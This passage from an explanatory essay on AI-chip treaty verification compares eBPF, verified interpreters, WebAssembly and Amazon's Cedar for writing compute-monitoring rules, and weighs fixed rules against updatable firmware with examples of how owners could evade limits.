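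Petrie and Aarne suggest a better defence for devices that report: periodically improve the classifier and rerun it on old logs. An owner who wants to stay hidden then has to deceive future versions as well. They also suggest using a language model to examine the logs. It might recognise disguises that a simple classifier would miss, but nobody could write a complete specification for its judgement.

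### Linux's experience with eBPF

For more than a decade, Linux has let users run small programs inside its kernel through a system called eBPF. Its uses include filtering network traffic and monitoring performance. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input (*Keel*, 2026).

Mistakes in the verifier have let attackers take over whole machines. At the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul gained full control of a Linux computer by exploiting an error in how the verifier tracked a value's possible range. The verifier also rejects some safe programs because its analysis is approximate. A system called BCF addresses this by asking an outside solver for a proof, which a checker in the kernel examines, much as a government would check a proof from a rival. But the *Keel*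 researchers found 13 previously unknown bugs in BCF's checker. An attacker could exploit some of them to forge a proof and make the checker accept an unsafe program. The researchers replaced it with a checker that they verified in Lean.

Programs can also misbehave without breaking the verifier's rules. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine types of bug that the verifier accepts. It also reports nine bugs found in existing eBPF programs, eight of which the programs' developers have fixed. The worst copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory into ordinary programs each time it handled a file name. The verifier could check the size of the destination but could not determine where the file name ended. A monitoring rule with the same mistake could copy an owner's secrets into a report.

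*eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that some other flaws arise between components, when one stage relies on a guarantee that another does not preserve. For example, a compiler may incorrectly translate a program that the verifier has approved. A treaty device could avoid this by interpreting rules directly, which is slower but needs no compiler on the device.

An eBPF rule could add up the entries in an operation log of limited length. It could not easily repeat an AI chip's calculations, because eBPF has no floating-point instructions. The eBPF verifier would also accept a program that always answered "compliant", since such a program is safe and finishes at once.

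### Verified interpreters and WebAssembly

Smaller systems can avoid much of the Linux verifier's complexity. Yuan and Talpin, who verified riotboot, also worked with other researchers to verify an eBPF interpreter for the same operating system, RIOT. Their interpreter checks memory accesses while a program runs, so it does not have to predict every access beforehand. These checks take extra time, but that would probably be acceptable on a guarantee processor that evaluates a rule only occasionally.

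WebAssembly, a program format originally designed for web browsers, allows much more. It has loops, its own memory and fractional numbers, so it could express nearly any monitoring rule, including one that repeats a chip's calculations. Its designers gave it a formal definition from the start, and Conrad Watt and colleagues later proved an interpreter correct in Isabelle. That interpreter could keep a rule away from the signing key as long as the surrounding firmware did not expose the key. WebAssembly does not guarantee that a program finishes, so the device would have to limit the number of steps. A complex WebAssembly rule would also be almost as hard for auditors to understand as any other general program.

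### Cedar's rules and formal model

Cedar is a language from Amazon for deciding who may do what in a computer system. *AutoCedar* (2026) sets out its structure. A policy is a finite set of rules that permit or forbid actions, and each rule can have conditions. A separate list, called the schema, names every fact that the conditions may use. A treaty rule in Cedar might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

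forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.trillionOperations > 100000000000000 }
unless { resource.jointApproval };
```

It blocks the export of any model above 10^26 operations unless the parties have approved it jointly. The count is in trillions because Cedar's 64-bit integers cannot hold 10^26. Cedar has no loops, so other trusted code would have to merge the logs, add up the total and pass it to Cedar. Cedar also could not trace a compute graph or repeat a calculation.

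These limits make the rules much easier to analyse. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language designed so that tools can translate policies exactly into logic. A tool can then compare two versions of a policy across all possible requests. Before signing an update, a government could use this comparison to check whether the new rules permit anything that the old ones forbade. Answering the same question for a general program could take months or be impractical.

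The schema could also protect owners from overreaching rules. If it contains no location data, no rule can depend on where a chip is. This would provide part of the protection that Dalrymple wanted from his first ruleset, without requiring a complete definition of "phoning home". The parties would have to make the schema harder to change than the rules, and still check that the code supplying the facts did not encode a location in another field.

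Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, such as an overflow, and this would be dangerous in a treaty device. In the example, an error in the `forbid` rule would leave only the `permit` rule, so the export would go ahead. A treaty interpreter should treat an error as a refusal or report it as a possible breach.

Cedar's interpreter is also not fully verified. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a readable model in Lean and a separate engine in Rust. The developers prove properties of the model, then test whether the two give the same answers. They found and fixed four bugs while modelling Cedar's policy validator and proving it sound. They considered writing a full implementation in Lean and proving it equivalent to the model, but Lean compiles to C, so a bug in its compiler could introduce security flaws. Verifying the Rust engine itself seems achievable for a language this small,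 since Ho and colleagues have done the same for much more complicated cryptographic code.

### The dispute over flexibility

Petrie and colleagues argue for general-purpose logic that the parties can update, because AI changes quickly and nobody knows which of its risks will prove most serious. Petrie and Aarne give the example of very large pre-training runs, in which models learn from huge amounts of text. These runs dominated leading AI development from 2020 to 2024, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then achieved strong results by using more computation to answer each question. A rule written only for pre-training would have stopped covering some important work within a few years.

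Replacing hardware is also slow and expensive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with a built-in change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Updatable firmware might avoid the delay and the expense.

However, the case against this is strong. The new rules that most need general programs are often ones nobody can specify. A device flexible enough to look for reinforcement learning would run a large program whose verdict had no proof, and would sign that verdict with the same key it uses for its proved counts. Every update is also another chance to add a flaw, as live migration was for the TDX Module. Baker and colleagues warn that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws,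 "especially for complex or dynamic mechanisms".

Baker and colleagues see advantages in separate devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors, which both sides should vet and keep as simple as possible. Many of the security experts they interviewed similarly favoured small areas of a chip dedicated to security. Baker and colleagues mainly prefer to separate security hardware from AI hardware, and they do not reject flexHEGs, which they classify among the outside devices.

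Outside devices measure imprecisely, so Baker and colleagues say these devices suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. But a small share of a large fleet may be enough to train a forbidden model. If the measurements had a 5% margin of error, a state with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Both sides would still have to trust the code that analyses the measurements.

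A narrow rule can fail the treaty as much as a bug in the counter would, even when its measurements are exact. An owner could train 12 separate networks with 9 × 10^25 operations each and combine them outside the monitored chips, sending each question to the most suitable network. The combined system would have used almost 11 times the limit, but a formally verified device would have reported each of the 12 training runs as compliant.

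General logic would not necessarily catch this owner either. Petrie and colleagues say that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect that each network belonged to a larger system. They suggest setting limits that account for such tricks and requiring developers to report basic details of their training runs, so that regulators can look for many similar runs. The first remedy needs only a new parameter and the second works mostly outside the firmware, so in this case being able to adjust the treaty would help more than having a flexible processor.

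The best choice therefore depends on the rule. General programs add little for counts and thresholds, and a restricted language can handle new combinations of facts that the device already measures. General programs are most useful for new kinds of analysis. Until someone can specify what a correct answer is for such an analysis, it would be safer to treat its results as a reason for inspectors to ask questions than as a signed statement of compliance.

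The hardware estimate in the table below comes from Petrie and Aarne. The other times are rough judgements based on the proof and review efforts described earlier, and they exclude political negotiations.

| Design | Initial audit burden | Audit after a change | What it can check | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Lowest: one rule and its specification | The whole rule | One condition | Months in firmware; 3.7 to 7.9 years in AI chips |
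| Rule with parameters | Slightly higher: also the permitted range of each setting | Only the new values | The same condition with different limits | Days |
| Restricted language with a verified interpreter | Moderate: the language definition, the interpreter's proof and the code that supplies facts | The new rule, with help from automatic comparison | Combinations of facts that the device already supplies | Days to weeks |
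| General program in an isolation kernel | Highest: about 8,000 lines for a kernel like seL4, plus the rule program | The whole new program, but not the kernel | Anything a program can compute from the measurements | Weeks without a proof; months to years with one |
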